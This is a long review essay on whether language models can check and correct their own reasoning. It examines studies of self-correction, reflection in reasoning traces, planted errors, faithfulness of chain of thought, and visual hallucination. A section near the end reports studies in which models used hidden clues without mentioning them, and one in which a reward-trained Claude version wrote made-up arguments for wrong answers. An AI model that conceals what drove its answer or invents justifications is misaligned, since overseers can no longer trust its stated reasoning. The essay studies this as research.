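Self-checking mostly lowered the accuracy of 2023 models. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to review their answers and then answer again using that review. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on a multiple-choice commonsense test fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

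Earlier studies had reported gains, but they used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. When Huang and colleagues used this method, GPT-3.5 rose to 89.7% on the common-sense test. The method makes that score less impressive, because telling the model to try again on a multiple-choice question rules out an option. They also found that a debate between copies of a model did worse than a majority vote when both used nine responses (83.0% against 88.2% on GSM8K).

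A year later, reinforcement learning made it worthwhile for a model to review its own answers without outside help. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to make two attempts at each mathematics problem. Between attempts, they told the model that there might be an error, but not whether there was one.

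Training had two stages. The first rewarded a correct second attempt while holding the first attempt close to what the original model would have written. The second rewarded both attempts and added a bonus to the second,

α × (reward of second attempt − reward of first attempt)

where α is a positive constant. The bonus is positive when the model turns a wrong answer into a right one and negative when it does the reverse. Without such measures, the model tended to learn an easier strategy, which was to make the first answer as good as possible and then leave it alone.

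The table gives the results as percentages of all problems.

| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Fine-tuning on wrong solutions paired with right ones | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Two-attempt reinforcement learning | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

Before training, reviewing its answers lowered the model's accuracy by 11.2 points. After training, it raised accuracy by 4.4 points. Of that 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong ones. On mathematics, then, the model mostly learned when to leave its answers unchanged. It also corrected a somewhat larger share of its wrong answers, about 14.5% compared with roughly 10% before training, but it had fewer of them to correct. On programming problems,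 which the researchers gave to Gemini 1.0 Pro, most of the improvement came from corrections, as the share of problems that went from wrong to right rose from 7.9% to 15.2%.

Reinforcement learning that rewarded only a single attempt raised first-attempt accuracy to 61.8%, but accuracy fell to 59.4% after the model reviewed its answers. Rewarding correct answers is therefore not enough to teach a model to review a finished answer. Models such as DeepSeek-R1 can instead check their work within the reasoning trace, before they commit to an answer, so a check that changes the answer can also change the reward.

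### Checks inside a reasoning trace

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, examined how often self-checks change anything. They collected 3,427 traces on mathematics problems from each of eight reasoning models. A language model marked every line where a trace reached a possible answer, and the researchers counted everything after the first marked line as reflection.

More than 90% of the reflections confirmed the previous answer, right or wrong. For most models, fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. Reflection used between 16.8% and 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

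The 2% figure understates how well reflection works, because it is a share of all reflections, including those that follow an answer that was already right. It also excludes errors that a model catches before it reaches its first answer. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) partly fills that gap by examining rechecks of intermediate results, and similarly finds that most confirm the earlier result and that rechecks rarely find an error.

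Traces full of reflection are still useful for training. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two ordinary models on traces cut off at different points, from just after the first possible answer to just after the sixth, while keeping the total amount of text equal. The models trained on the longest traces scored about 4 points higher than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of that gain and the reflection that followed for only 0.3, so the models learned to solve problems better from the longer traces but learned little about correcting a wrong answer.

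The content of the check may matter more than its length. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found only five failed answers that DeepSeek-R1 corrected by checking afterward, and all five corrections were to formatting. For 62 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ had failed to correct a wrong answer, the researchers cut the trace after that answer and prompted the model to ask what had caused the error, what would follow if an assumption were different, and whether to change strategy. Prompts like these could correct some of the failures, though the experiment does not show which of the three helped.

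*Illusions of reflection* (2025) tested models on open-ended tasks outside mathematics. Reflection raised every model's pass rate, but 85% of the 567 attempts repeated the original kind of failure. Reasoning models gained no more than the others.

Training may make step-by-step checking worse. In *To Mix or To Merge* (2026), models became better at judging their own final answers as reinforcement learning went on, but could become worse at judging the full reasoning. A reward based only on the final answer could explain this. Another option is to train the checking directly. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), a model rewarded only for judging its own answers correctly also produced better answers.

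### An audit of 1,515 questions

A check that confirms a wrong answer wastes tokens. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* that it can also do harm, because reflection makes a model more committed to its false claims.

They built their questions from Requests for Comments (RFCs), the numbered documents that define internet standards. RFCs are public and precise, so a claim about one is easy to check. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the questions and answered each of them five times. The researchers kept 1,515 questions in four groups:

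- 439 lookup questions, such as which older document RFC 3866 replaced, where at least four of the five answers were wrong and the answers agreed with one another
- 500 "why" questions without false premises, where all five answers were right
- 484 "why" questions with three false statements planted in them, where at least four answers failed to correct all three
- 92 questions of that same kind, where all five answers corrected all three

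The paper's headline rates come from this sorting. It reports hallucination rates of 62.54% for lookup questions (439 of 702) and 56.08% for questions with planted errors (484 of 863), and says that the model resisted false guidance in only 10.66% of cases (92 of the same 863). Each rate is the share of questions that met the conditions for a group, in a dataset built to provoke errors. The criterion for resisting false guidance was also very strict, since one incomplete answer out of five excluded a question. The other 287 questions with planted errors fit neither group.

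OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, under human supervision, then split each trace into claims and marked the false ones. It labeled each false claim as accepted, corrected or rejected in the rest of the trace. It also counted reflections, where the model that wrote the trace evaluated its own reasoning.

| Average per trace | "Why" questions, answered correctly | Lookup questions, answered wrongly | Planted errors, not all corrected |
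|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 36.8 | 52.7 | 38.7 |
| False claims | 0.25 | 6.73 | 7.01 |
| Reflections | 4.40 | 9.33 | 7.12 |
| Hedging words ("perhaps", "maybe") | 16.9 | 37.1 | 25.7 |
| Model's own false claims later corrected or rejected | 26% | 54% | 44% |
| Repetitions of each key claim | 1.31 | 1.42 | 2.06 |

In the traces about RFC 3866, DeepSeek-R1 failed to correct a false memory by checking itself. It remembered the document as being about email headers, when it is about language tags in a directory protocol. It repeatedly stopped to check, but could only check against the same faulty memory. At one point it wrote as though it had searched the web, and quoted a supposedly official page that gave the false title. It concluded that RFC 3866 had not replaced anything.

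In another case, the question assumed that the UDP checksum, a simple error-detecting sum, prevents attackers from forging a cryptographic code. DeepSeek-R1 wrote that the code should already protect itself and that the idea seemed contradictory. It then looked for ways the premise might still be true, and ended by explaining why the standard probably requires the checksum, without correcting the error it had flagged.

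These examples fit the claim that reflection can reinforce an error, but the averages are much weaker evidence for it. Lu and colleagues emphasise an average of 9.33 reflections against 4.40, a ratio of 2.12. But the first number comes from questions about dates, authors and document numbers, and the second from questions that ask for an explanation. A model may well reflect more when it can't recall a number than when it explains a design it knows. Difficulty could therefore cause both the reflection and the error, with neither causing the other. The wrong traces were also longer, and per claim they contained only about 1.5 times as many reflections.

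The paper's description of the hedging is simply wrong. It reports 220% more hedging words, but 37.1 is 2.2 times 16.9, or 120% more.

A fairer analysis would compare the 484 failures on questions with planted errors with the 92 successes on the same kind of question, but the paper's table of reflections omits the successes. The paper does report that traces averaged 1,254 tokens for the successes and 1,173 for the failures, so longer reasoning was not associated with failure on these questions.

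Two other rows of the table fit poorly with the idea that reflection amplifies errors. In the group with the most reflection, the model later corrected or rejected more than half of its own false claims, twice the share in the correct traces. It also repeated its key claims hardly more often than in the correct traces. Repetition was clearly more frequent only in the group with planted errors, where it resembles the flaw repetition that Yao and colleagues looked for. Even in that group, the model corrected or rejected about three quarters of the planted statements. A trace could still count as a failure if the model corrected or rejected two of its three planted statements.

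Lu and colleagues also did not measure confidence, although their explanation depends on it. They acknowledge that they based their account of misplaced confidence on reading the traces.

### Putting a correction into the trace

The second experiment in the same study tests cause and effect better because it changes the trace. The researchers chose 40 hallucinated traces and used OpenAI's o3 to find the first false claim in each. o3 then wrote a correction in the style of the trace, opening with a word such as "Hmm". The researchers inserted the correction before, at or after the false claim, deleted the rest of the trace and had a model continue from there. For comparison, they inserted a false claim into 30 correct traces. Human reviewers judged all 150 results.

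The continuing model repeated 71.83% of the corrections or clearly built them into its reasoning, but only 22.5% of the edits reversed the hallucinated outcome. Lu and colleagues call this "chain disloyalty" and conclude that reasoning chains resist correction. Early corrections had more effect than later ones.

However, DeepSeek-R1 wrote the original traces, and a much smaller distilled model, DeepSeek-R1-14B, continued them. The 22.5% figure therefore does not measure how well DeepSeek-R1 responds to corrections of its own errors. Von Recum and colleagues found that the continuing model's ability matters a great deal when one model takes over another's trace, and a 14B model probably knows less about obscure internet standards than DeepSeek-R1.

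The test of success was also strict. Each edit corrected only one claim, but it failed if the new answer contained any factual error, and the hallucinated traces in the audit contained about seven false claims on average. In one of the paper's examples, the correction led the model to drop a false claim, but another remained in the answer, so this partial repair counted as a failure. A useful baseline would be to cut the trace at the same place and let the 14B model continue without a correction. If its answers improved in, say, 5% of cases, the 22.5% would look quite good.

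So a correct statement in the trace is often not enough to make the answer correct. The experiment can't distinguish a model that doesn't use the correction from one that uses it and then makes another mistake.

### Silent recovery from planted errors

Studies that plant errors in mathematics problems paint a far more favourable picture. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished response, and compared how often the model still reached the right answer. The "blind spot" is

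1 − (accuracy with the error in the response) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

Language models without reasoning training often fail to correct errors in their own responses that they would correct in a user's message. This blind spot, measured as the relative drop in the correction rate, averaged 64.5% across 14 such models. At that average, a model that corrected 80% of the errors in a user's message would correct only about 28% of the same errors in its own response. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models could often make the correction but did not start it unprompted. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot.

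Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, found that reasoning models can recover from errors without writing "wait" or anything similar. They inserted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the thinking of four models and let each one continue. In one case, the model's thinking carried the error through to a conclusion of $20, but its final answer was the correct $18.

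Such silent recoveries made up 55–78% of cases for three distilled DeepSeek models on GSM8K problems, while visible corrections made up less than 6%. By contrast, Qwen3-4B visibly corrected 42.7% of the errors on GSM8K and 81.9% on MATH-500, and silently recovered in another 20.1% and 10.8%, respectively.

The researchers tested whether the models had memorised the answers to these well-known problems, or had ignored the trace and solved the problem again from the question. The models also recovered on newly written problems, and they still recovered when the question was hidden. However, a model may have recovered without detecting the error. It usually writes out a short solution after it finishes thinking, and it could take the numbers from the trace and add 3 and 4 correctly this time.

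To look for an internal signal, Phan and colleagues ran 1,000 problems twice, once normally and once with a planted error from which the model silently recovered. Both runs ended in the right answer. At each layer of the network, they averaged the model's activations over the words of the answer and subtracted the normal run from the recovery run. The average difference over all the problems is what they call the critique vector,

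v = average of (activations in recovery run − activations in normal run)

A simple classifier could tell runs with a damaged trace from runs without one almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.996. That alone proves little, because the inputs themselves differ. But the activations also differed between damaged runs that recovered and damaged runs that did not, which is harder to explain by the damage alone. When the researchers translated the vector into the words it makes more likely, "wrongly" and "Nope" ranked at the top for Qwen3-4B, and "Wait" for the 32B DeepSeek model.

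They then strengthened or weakened the signal by adding a multiple of the vector to the activations as the model wrote. On GSM8K problems with planted errors, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 77% to nearly 90% with the vector added and fell to slightly above 50% with it subtracted, which is good evidence that the vector affects recovery. On the task of finding the faulty step in someone else's solution, the gains were around 4 or 5 points, and Qwen3-4B sometimes became more likely to reject a correct solution. Strengthening the signal seems to make a model more likely to judge any solution wrong, as well as better at detecting real errors.

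The benefit on problems without planted errors was small and uneven. The 32B model gained 3.4 points on the 2024 AIME, which is one problem out of 30, and the 14B model lost a point on GSM8K. The paper reports a gain of 5.2 points for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, from 57.7% to 62.9%, but elsewhere it reports 96% for the same model on the same test without the vector. The two baselines must come from different set-ups.

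The models rarely recovered from their own errors. When no errors were planted, the 32B model's thinking reached a wrong conclusion on 5.5% of GSM8K problems. Its final answer was still right in about one in eleven of those cases (0.5% of all problems). Across the four models and two tests, this share ranged from zero to about 11%.

Tsui found something similar by moving models' own uncorrected errors into a user's message. The models then caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. Some of the gap between planted and natural errors must come from problem difficulty. Researchers can plant an error such as 3 + 4 = 6 in a problem that is easy for the model, while the model's own errors cluster in problems that are hard for it.

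### Why practice on planted errors did not carry over

Although models handle planted errors well, training on such errors may not teach them to correct their own. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on three small models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, which had to multiply four-digit numbers and solve 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles.

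They fine-tuned each model on worked solutions, a fifth of which contained one to four planted errors. Each error was followed by the sentence "Ah! I made a mistake" and then the correct step. The training skipped the wrong steps, so the models learned to recognise and correct errors without learning to make them. They also trained a second version of each model only on solutions without errors.

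The planted errors improved multiplication by less than 5 points. On Sudoku, two models gained about 10 points and the third gained nothing.

To find out why, the researchers cut solutions off just after an error and let the models continue. They had planted some of the errors, while others occurred naturally in the output of the version trained on clean solutions. Qwen2.5 detected 94% of the planted Sudoku errors but only 8% of the natural ones. On multiplication, it detected 78% of the natural errors but corrected only 40%, compared with 99% of the planted ones. When it failed to correct a natural error, it repeated the same wrong step a quarter of the time, sometimes right after writing that it had made a mistake.

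The planted errors seem to have differed from real ones mainly in where they occurred. For multiplication, Wu and colleagues generated 10,000 planted errors at each point where a model had gone wrong, and for at least 95% of the natural errors, the exact same wrong step was among them. The training therefore covered the right kinds of error but put them in random places. Most planted errors fall at steps the model would have got right, so they look out of place in a way that its own errors do not. This would also explain the repetition, since a second attempt at the same step tends to give the same result.

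It also explains why Tsui could report success with a similar method. Fine-tuning an 8B model on 5,306 reasoning traces that included corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%. But Tsui measured the blind spot by recovery from planted errors, and the models that Wu and colleagues trained also did well on those.

Wu and colleagues conclude that a model needs to practise on its own errors, as it does in reinforcement learning. They did not run reinforcement learning on these tasks, so their experiments support only part of this conclusion. Their "natural" errors also came from a related model, and the tested model's own errors might be even harder for it to catch. Kumar and colleagues had earlier seen the same failure in a larger model. As they fine-tuned it on a fixed set of corrections, it got better at correcting the original model's first attempts but worse at correcting its own.

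## Whether the written reasoning determines the answer

An error that a model misses when checking its own work does not always make the answer wrong. The answer may not depend on the faulty step, and sometimes may hardly depend on the written reasoning.

Reasoning can be sound or faulty, and an answer can be right or wrong, which gives four combinations. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B attempt 146 competition problems, and mathematics graduate students checked the reasoning. The paper's percentages imply these counts.

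| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | 58 | 0 |
| Faulty reasoning | 59 | 29 |

A grader who scores only the answers sees 80% accuracy and misses that half of the right answers rest on faulty reasoning. The same grader would also give no credit for sound reasoning followed by a wrong answer. There are no such cases here, and they should usually be rare, because the model would have to write a different answer from the one it had just worked out. Yao and colleagues found such mismatches in at most 4.6% of wrong answers.

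The students graded strictly, counting a solution as faulty if it guessed a general rule from a few cases, even if it contained no false statement. None of the 13 solutions with correct answers to International Mathematical Olympiad problems passed. The solutions averaged only five steps, so the students probably graded the finished write-ups and not the much longer thinking before them, which may have contained some of the missing justification.

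### A right answer through false steps

One of the problems concerns a triangle ABC in which AB is 5 and AC is longer. The line that bisects the angle at A meets BC at D. E is the foot of the perpendicular from B to that line, with AE = 3 and BE = 4. The question asks for

(AC + AB) / (AC − AB) × ED

The model's solution puts A at (0, 0), E at (3, 0) and B at (3, 4), and uses x for the length of AC. To locate D, it uses 0 instead of 4 for B's height. This places C on the bisector, which is impossible. The algebra then leads to 5(x − 3) / (x − 5), and the solution gives its value as 3 on the grounds that x is greater than 5. But the expression equals 7 when x is 10, and no x above 5 makes it 3.

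But 3 is the right answer, even though the model's written algebra can't have produced it. With B's height entered correctly, ED is 3(x − 5) / (x + 5), and everything except the 3 cancels.

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) call such a jump to the correct result a miracle step in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with rewards for final answers only, then sorted the faulty solutions that led to right answers.

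| How the faulty solution reached the right answer | Cases |
|---|---|
| It skipped a necessary check, such as ruling out x = 0 before dividing by x | 34 |
| The numbers happened to work out, as when cancelling the 6s in 16/64 gives 1/4 | 22 |
| It generalised from a few cases to a rule that happened to be true | 21 |
| It took a miracle step | 21 |
| It made an unproved assumption that happened to hold | 18 |
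| The error made no difference, as when x = −5 replaces x = 5 but the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

To find out where miracle steps come from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without writing any reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for the other types. They suspect that the model memorised some answers during pretraining. The difference between the two rates is based on few cases, and an answer can appear among 64 candidates without the model knowing that it is correct. Still, for many of these problems the model had some access to the answer before it wrote any steps.

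Larger models also reach right answers through faulty reasoning. Mang and colleagues tested two of them on 32 questions that the small model had only ever got right that way. GPT-5 got 29 right, 4 of them through faulty reasoning, and o4-mini got 25 right, 12 of them through faulty reasoning. The questions were chosen because they tend to produce this problem, so the rates should be lower on other questions. Rewarding the small model for sound solutions, scored against a rubric for each problem, reduced its miracle steps by 71%.

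The problem also occurs outside competition mathematics. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports that 50–69% of right answers from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters came with flawed reasoning. The rate was highest on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts. These figures depend on the study's cut-off for an acceptable reasoning score.

### Errors that the answer never uses

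A reasoning model's trace contains many abandoned attempts, and an error in one of them may have no effect on the answer. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used Google's Gemini models to split traces from DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and GPT-OSS-120B into small steps, link each step to the earlier ones it drew on, and judge whether the step was valid.

Of the faulty steps, 79.6% were not linked to a final answer, either directly or through other steps, while 6.0% were linked to a right answer and 14.4% to a wrong one. The models made these errors themselves, so the result complements the experiments with planted errors. It also helps explain how reasoning traces with many mistakes can still reach the right answer.

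The 79.6% may be too high, because if Gemini missed a link, an error that was used would be counted as unused. On traces that people had annotated, its links scored 0.65 on a measure where 1 means perfect agreement. The links also describe only how the text reads, and testing whether a step affects the answer requires changing the step. When Lee and colleagues hid individual steps from QwQ-32B and measured how much its later predictions changed, Gemini's links matched the results little better than links that connected each step to its nearest neighbours.

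### Changing a step and letting the model continue

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu altered the written reasoning of language models, mainly Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small Google model without reasoning training. They started from 7,691 questions that the model had answered correctly in at least three steps. They altered one step a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue from there. On GSM8K, they changed a number or an operator. On the other question sets, they inserted a false argument, such as a claim that a wrong option was correct.

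Suppose a step adds 3 apples to 5 and gets 8, and the altered version adds 7 and gets 12. There are three possible outcomes:

- The answer ignores the error. The model carries on as if the step had been right and answers 8.
- The model repairs the error. It points out that the problem gives 3, not 7, and answers 8.
- The error reaches the answer, which is 12.

The table shows how often each happened in 21,238 continuations. Keyword rules sorted some of them, and a language model judged 3,952 cases that the rules left unclear.

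| Questions | Accuracy before the change | Ignored | Repaired | Reached the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard, difficult reasoning tasks | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |
| All | 67.5% | 45.3% | 26.9% | 27.8% |

The 27% repair rate is probably much too high. Two people labelled 500 of the continuations without seeing the original labels, and they judged that the model had ignored the error in 86 of the 119 supposed repairs. The judge had been instructed to count a continuation as a repair if it used the right number without comment. Across four versions of those instructions, the share of right answers labelled "ignored" ranged from 4% to 89%. But the two people agreed in every case on whether the error had reached the answer.

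The harder the question set, the more often the error reached the answer. But the sets differ in other ways, and only GSM8K had altered numbers, so Jia and Mu also swapped the two kinds of error. False arguments on GSM8K reached the answer in 6.5% of cases, which is still low. Altered numbers in a multistep arithmetic task from BIG-Bench Hard reached it in 64.5%, about 16 times the GSM8K rate for the same kind of change. Adding 1 to a number had about as much effect as more than doubling it.

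Of the variation their statistical model explains, Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% to difficulty and 0.8% to the kind of change. The model may explain only a small part of the total variation. The kind of change did matter a great deal within multistep arithmetic, where false arguments reached the answer in only 18.6% of cases.

The gap between MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard is less certain than it appears in the table. In the human check, 14 of 35 BIG-Bench Hard answers marked wrong were correct but had been misread by the scoring program. In a small random sample, the error carried through to the final answer in 6 of 25 BIG-Bench Hard cases and 4 of 27 MMLU cases, a difference too small to tell the sets apart. The multistep arithmetic result is more reliable because its answers are whole numbers, which the program scored differently.

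Llama-3.1-8B was less accurate than Gemma on all three sets and also let more errors through: 12.4% on GSM8K, 62.8% on MMLU and 65.5% on BIG-Bench Hard. This fits the idea that the rate depends on how hard a question is for the particular model.

A distilled DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters let through far fewer, at 5.1%, 2.7% and 16.8%. Jia and Mu attribute the lower rates to reinforcement learning, although DeepSeek made its distilled models by fine-tuning alone. The test was also easier for this model, because Jia and Mu altered only the steps it wrote after it had finished thinking. The unaltered thinking, which contained the right answer, was presumably still there to copy from.

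They also tried changing Gemma's activations to control whether an error reached the answer. A classifier could partly predict this from the activations, but pushing them along the classifier's direction had almost no effect. A stronger push along eight directions corrected about a quarter of the wrong answers. Phan and colleagues had more success with their critique vector, but in different models and on easier problems.

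### What an error in the trace says about the answer

Gemma's answers to school mathematics questions stayed right 96% of the time despite one false step in the reasoning, so such a step is weak evidence that the answer is wrong. In multistep arithmetic, the same kind of false step made the answer wrong about two-thirds of the time. A reader who finds an error therefore needs to know roughly how hard the question is for that model before discounting the answer.

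An error the model makes itself is probably a worse sign than a planted one, since Jia and Mu planted errors only on questions the model had already answered correctly. The model's comments on a step also give some indication of whether the step is correct. In the traces that Lee and colleagues examined, 78.1% of the steps that received an approving remark were correct, compared with 45.6% of those that received a negative one.

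Jia and Mu go further and conclude that on easy tasks the model ignores its own reasoning, so the trace is uninformative. Their experiment doesn't establish this. They changed one step and left the earlier ones in place, so a model that ignored the changed step could still have relied on the earlier ones. A stronger test would remove or corrupt all the steps.

The reader's purpose also matters. A correct answer of 3 doesn't help a student learn to solve the triangle problem if the method in the trace is wrong.

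### Clues that the trace leaves out

A trace can give a false account of how the model reached its answer even if every step in it is true and valid. Researchers test for this by adding a clue to a question. If the model follows the clue, they check whether the trace mentions it.

In April 2025 Anthropic published results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on multiple-choice questions that contained clues to an answer. Some clues attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, and others put it in fake metadata. When the models used a clue, Claude's trace mentioned it 25% of the time and R1's mentioned it 39% of the time. Traces that omitted the clue were longer on average, so a preference for short explanations can't be the reason for the omissions.

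Anthropic then rewarded a version of Claude for choosing wrong answers that the clues pointed to. The model learned to choose these answers on more than 99% of the questions, but in most of the tests its traces mentioned the clue less than 2% of the time. Instead, the traces often contained a made-up argument for the wrong answer.

Leaving out the clue makes the account incomplete, though everything it says may be true, but making up an argument is hallucination in the ordinary sense, like the factors GPT-4 invented for prime numbers. A made-up argument is also harder to detect than an omission because it looks like a reason.

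*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful without naming the hint. For instance, a professor's opinion might lead a model to examine option C more closely and find a real argument for it. If that argument then determines the answer, the trace correctly reports the argument but omits the opinion that prompted it. Counting mentions of the hint can't distinguish this case from one in which the model chose C first and wrote the argument afterwards.

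The largest of these studies, Mehta's *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), is harder to interpret. It covered 9,154 trials on 11 models, with hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. In the main experiment, models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of ordinary trials, but when asked afterwards, they said they had noticed it in 99.4%. Mehta concludes that the models saw the hints and chose not to report them.

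The 20.7% figure cannot be compared with Anthropic's because it includes trials in which the model did not follow the hint. In one such trial, a tag marked the wrong meaning of "GDP" as verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the right meaning and explained why, without saying anything false or mentioning the tag.

Mehta's table of outcomes has a more useful number. Models chose the hinted wrong answer without mentioning the hint in 382 (10%) of the 3,819 main trials in which they weren't told to look for hints. Some of these may still be ordinary mistakes, because the trials had no matching run without hints.

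The 99.4% is also weak evidence that the models had noticed the hints earlier, because the follow-up question asked directly about hints, and a model could look back at the original question and find one. Mehta acknowledges that asking may have inflated the figure, which was 88–91% in later experiments.

When Mehta told models to check for hints, the models mentioned hints in every trial of the main experiment. Mehta detected mentions by searching for words such as "hint" and "metadata". With the same instruction, this search also flagged replies in 68.2% of 220 trials that contained no hints. A reply that there were no hints would apparently count as a false report, so the figure may overstate how often the instruction made models hallucinate hints. Someone would have to read the 150 flagged replies to know how many were really false.

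### When the model needs the steps

Anthropic notes that its questions may not have been hard enough to require written reasoning. A model that can pick an answer directly can write almost anything before giving it. A model that needs intermediate results to solve a problem has to record them somewhere, most obviously in its written reasoning.

In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, accepts that readers can't take everything in a chain of thought (CoT) at face value. But METR suggests thinking of the chain of thought more as a scratchpad that helps the model plan and remember earlier steps than as the model's account of its own reasoning. A scratchpad can leave out why the model chose a method and still contain the calculation that produced the answer.

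The multistep arithmetic result supports this view, since changing a number on the scratchpad usually changed the answer. HalluWorld also supports it, since GPT-5.5 could answer most of the questions about captured chess pieces only with thinking turned on.

The scratchpad argument applies only when the model has no shortcut to the answer. Anthropic found that models mentioned the clues less often on harder questions, which seems to conflict with the argument. But a clue that gives away the answer makes a hard question easy, because the model no longer needs to work through the problem, whatever its trace contains. A memorised answer may have had the same effect in the triangle problem.

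A user can test whether the written reasoning affects the answer by asking the same question several times with thinking turned off. If the model keeps answering correctly, the answer may depend little on the written reasoning, and an error in that reasoning is weaker evidence that the answer is wrong. If the model succeeds only with the written reasoning, the steps deserve a closer check. The result will differ between models, since a stronger model may not need to write out steps that a weaker one does.

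## Reasoning about images

When answering a question about a picture, models often describe something that is not there and then rely on their own description. They could check every step of their reasoning against the picture, which stays in their input throughout.

### How pictures and words share one input

A vision-language model converts a picture into a fixed set of image tokens, often hundreds or thousands. As *Dual-Latent Memory Routing for Vision-Language Reasoning* (2026) describes, the model then joins these to the question tokens in a single sequence. It adds everything it writes to the end of that sequence.

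To choose each new token, the model gives every earlier token a weight, called attention, which controls how much that token contributes. The weights add up to 1. If a model spread them evenly over v image tokens and t text tokens, the image's share would be

v / (v + t)

With 1,000 image tokens and a 100-token question, the image starts with 91% of the attention. Its share falls to 48% once the model has written 1,000 tokens, and to 20% after 4,000.

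Real models mostly don't concentrate on the image late in a long trace, although they could, because they don't spread attention evenly. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) reports that attention to the image peaks within the first few tens of tokens and then falls steadily, while attention to the model's own text keeps rising. *Don't Blink* (2026) points out that the harm from this decline depends on the task. A model that has already copied the right numbers from a chart may not need the chart to add them up.

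Here is an invented trace in which the user has asked for a description of a photo. The photo shows a plate of pasta and a glass on a table, but no fork.

1. There is a plate of pasta and a glass on a table.
2. Someone is about to eat, so there is a fork beside the plate.
3. The fork and the single glass suggest a meal for one.

The answer is "A meal for one, with pasta, a fork and a glass." The model adds the fork at step 2, as a guess based on how meals usually look, and at step 3 treats it as something it saw. When the model writes the answer, its input includes two sentences that mention a fork, although the picture doesn't show one.

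Researchers often measure such errors with CHAIR_S, the share of descriptions that mention at least one absent object. This description would count as hallucinated.

### Reasoning models and their base models

In *More Thinking, Less Seeing?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared eight reasoning models with their base models, which were versions of Qwen2.5-VL with 3 or 7 billion parameters. All eight reasoning models did worse overall than their base models on five perception benchmarks, where the main difficulty is seeing what is in the picture.

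Models trained by reinforcement learning alone lost less than those that had supervised fine-tuning first. Yao and colleagues found the opposite for factual questions, but neither study controlled the training data.

The attention analysis is consistent with drift. A reasoning model attended less to the image than its base model did, especially in the deeper layers, and more to the words of the instruction. Its attention to the image fell further when the researchers pushed it towards longer reasoning traces.

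But longer traces alone can't explain much of this. On perception questions, the traces of the nine models in a later test averaged only 90 to 188 tokens. If attention were spread evenly across tokens, 150 extra tokens would lower the image's share from 91% to 80%. The training itself probably changed how attention is distributed in the models.

Accuracy tended to rise and then fall as reasoning traces grew longer, and it peaked at shorter traces on perception tasks than on mathematics tasks. Removing the content of the traces lowered accuracy on both.

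To summarise this trade-off, Liu, Xu and colleagues propose a measure called RH-AUC. They run a model at several trace lengths and record its reasoning accuracy, R, and its perception accuracy, H, at each one. They rescale both so that the lowest value is 0 and the highest is 1, sort the pairs by R, and take the area under the line that joins them:

RH-AUC = Σ ½ × (Rᵢ₊₁ − Rᵢ) × (Hᵢ₊₁ + Hᵢ)

Suppose reasoning accuracy is 40%, 45% and 50% with short, medium and long traces, while perception accuracy is 60%, 58% and 50%. The rescaled (reasoning, perception) pairs are (0, 1), (0.5, 0.8) and (1, 0), and the area under the curve is 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.65. A higher score means that perception stays more accurate at the trace lengths where reasoning is good.

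The nine models scored between 0.46 and 0.63, but the rescaling makes these numbers hard to interpret. If each model's results are rescaled separately, a fall in perception from 60% to 50% can produce the same score as a fall from 60% to 59%. ThinkLite-VL-7B was more accurate than Ocean-R1-3B on both perception (63.3% against 52.8%) and reasoning (50.4% against 45.6%), but its RH-AUC was slightly lower (0.52 against 0.53). RH-AUC therefore describes the shape of the trade-off and is a poor measure of how often a model hallucinates.

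Newer results are mixed. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports more visual hallucination in thinking models than in ordinary ones on all three of its image benchmarks. For example, the rates were 37.1% against 24.1% on visual puzzles and 14.8% against 11.2% on MathVista, a set of mathematics problems with pictures. But the thinking models neglected the image less often, at 20.0% against 36.6% on MathVista. This may be because a model that writes more about a picture has more chances both to use it and to misdescribe it.

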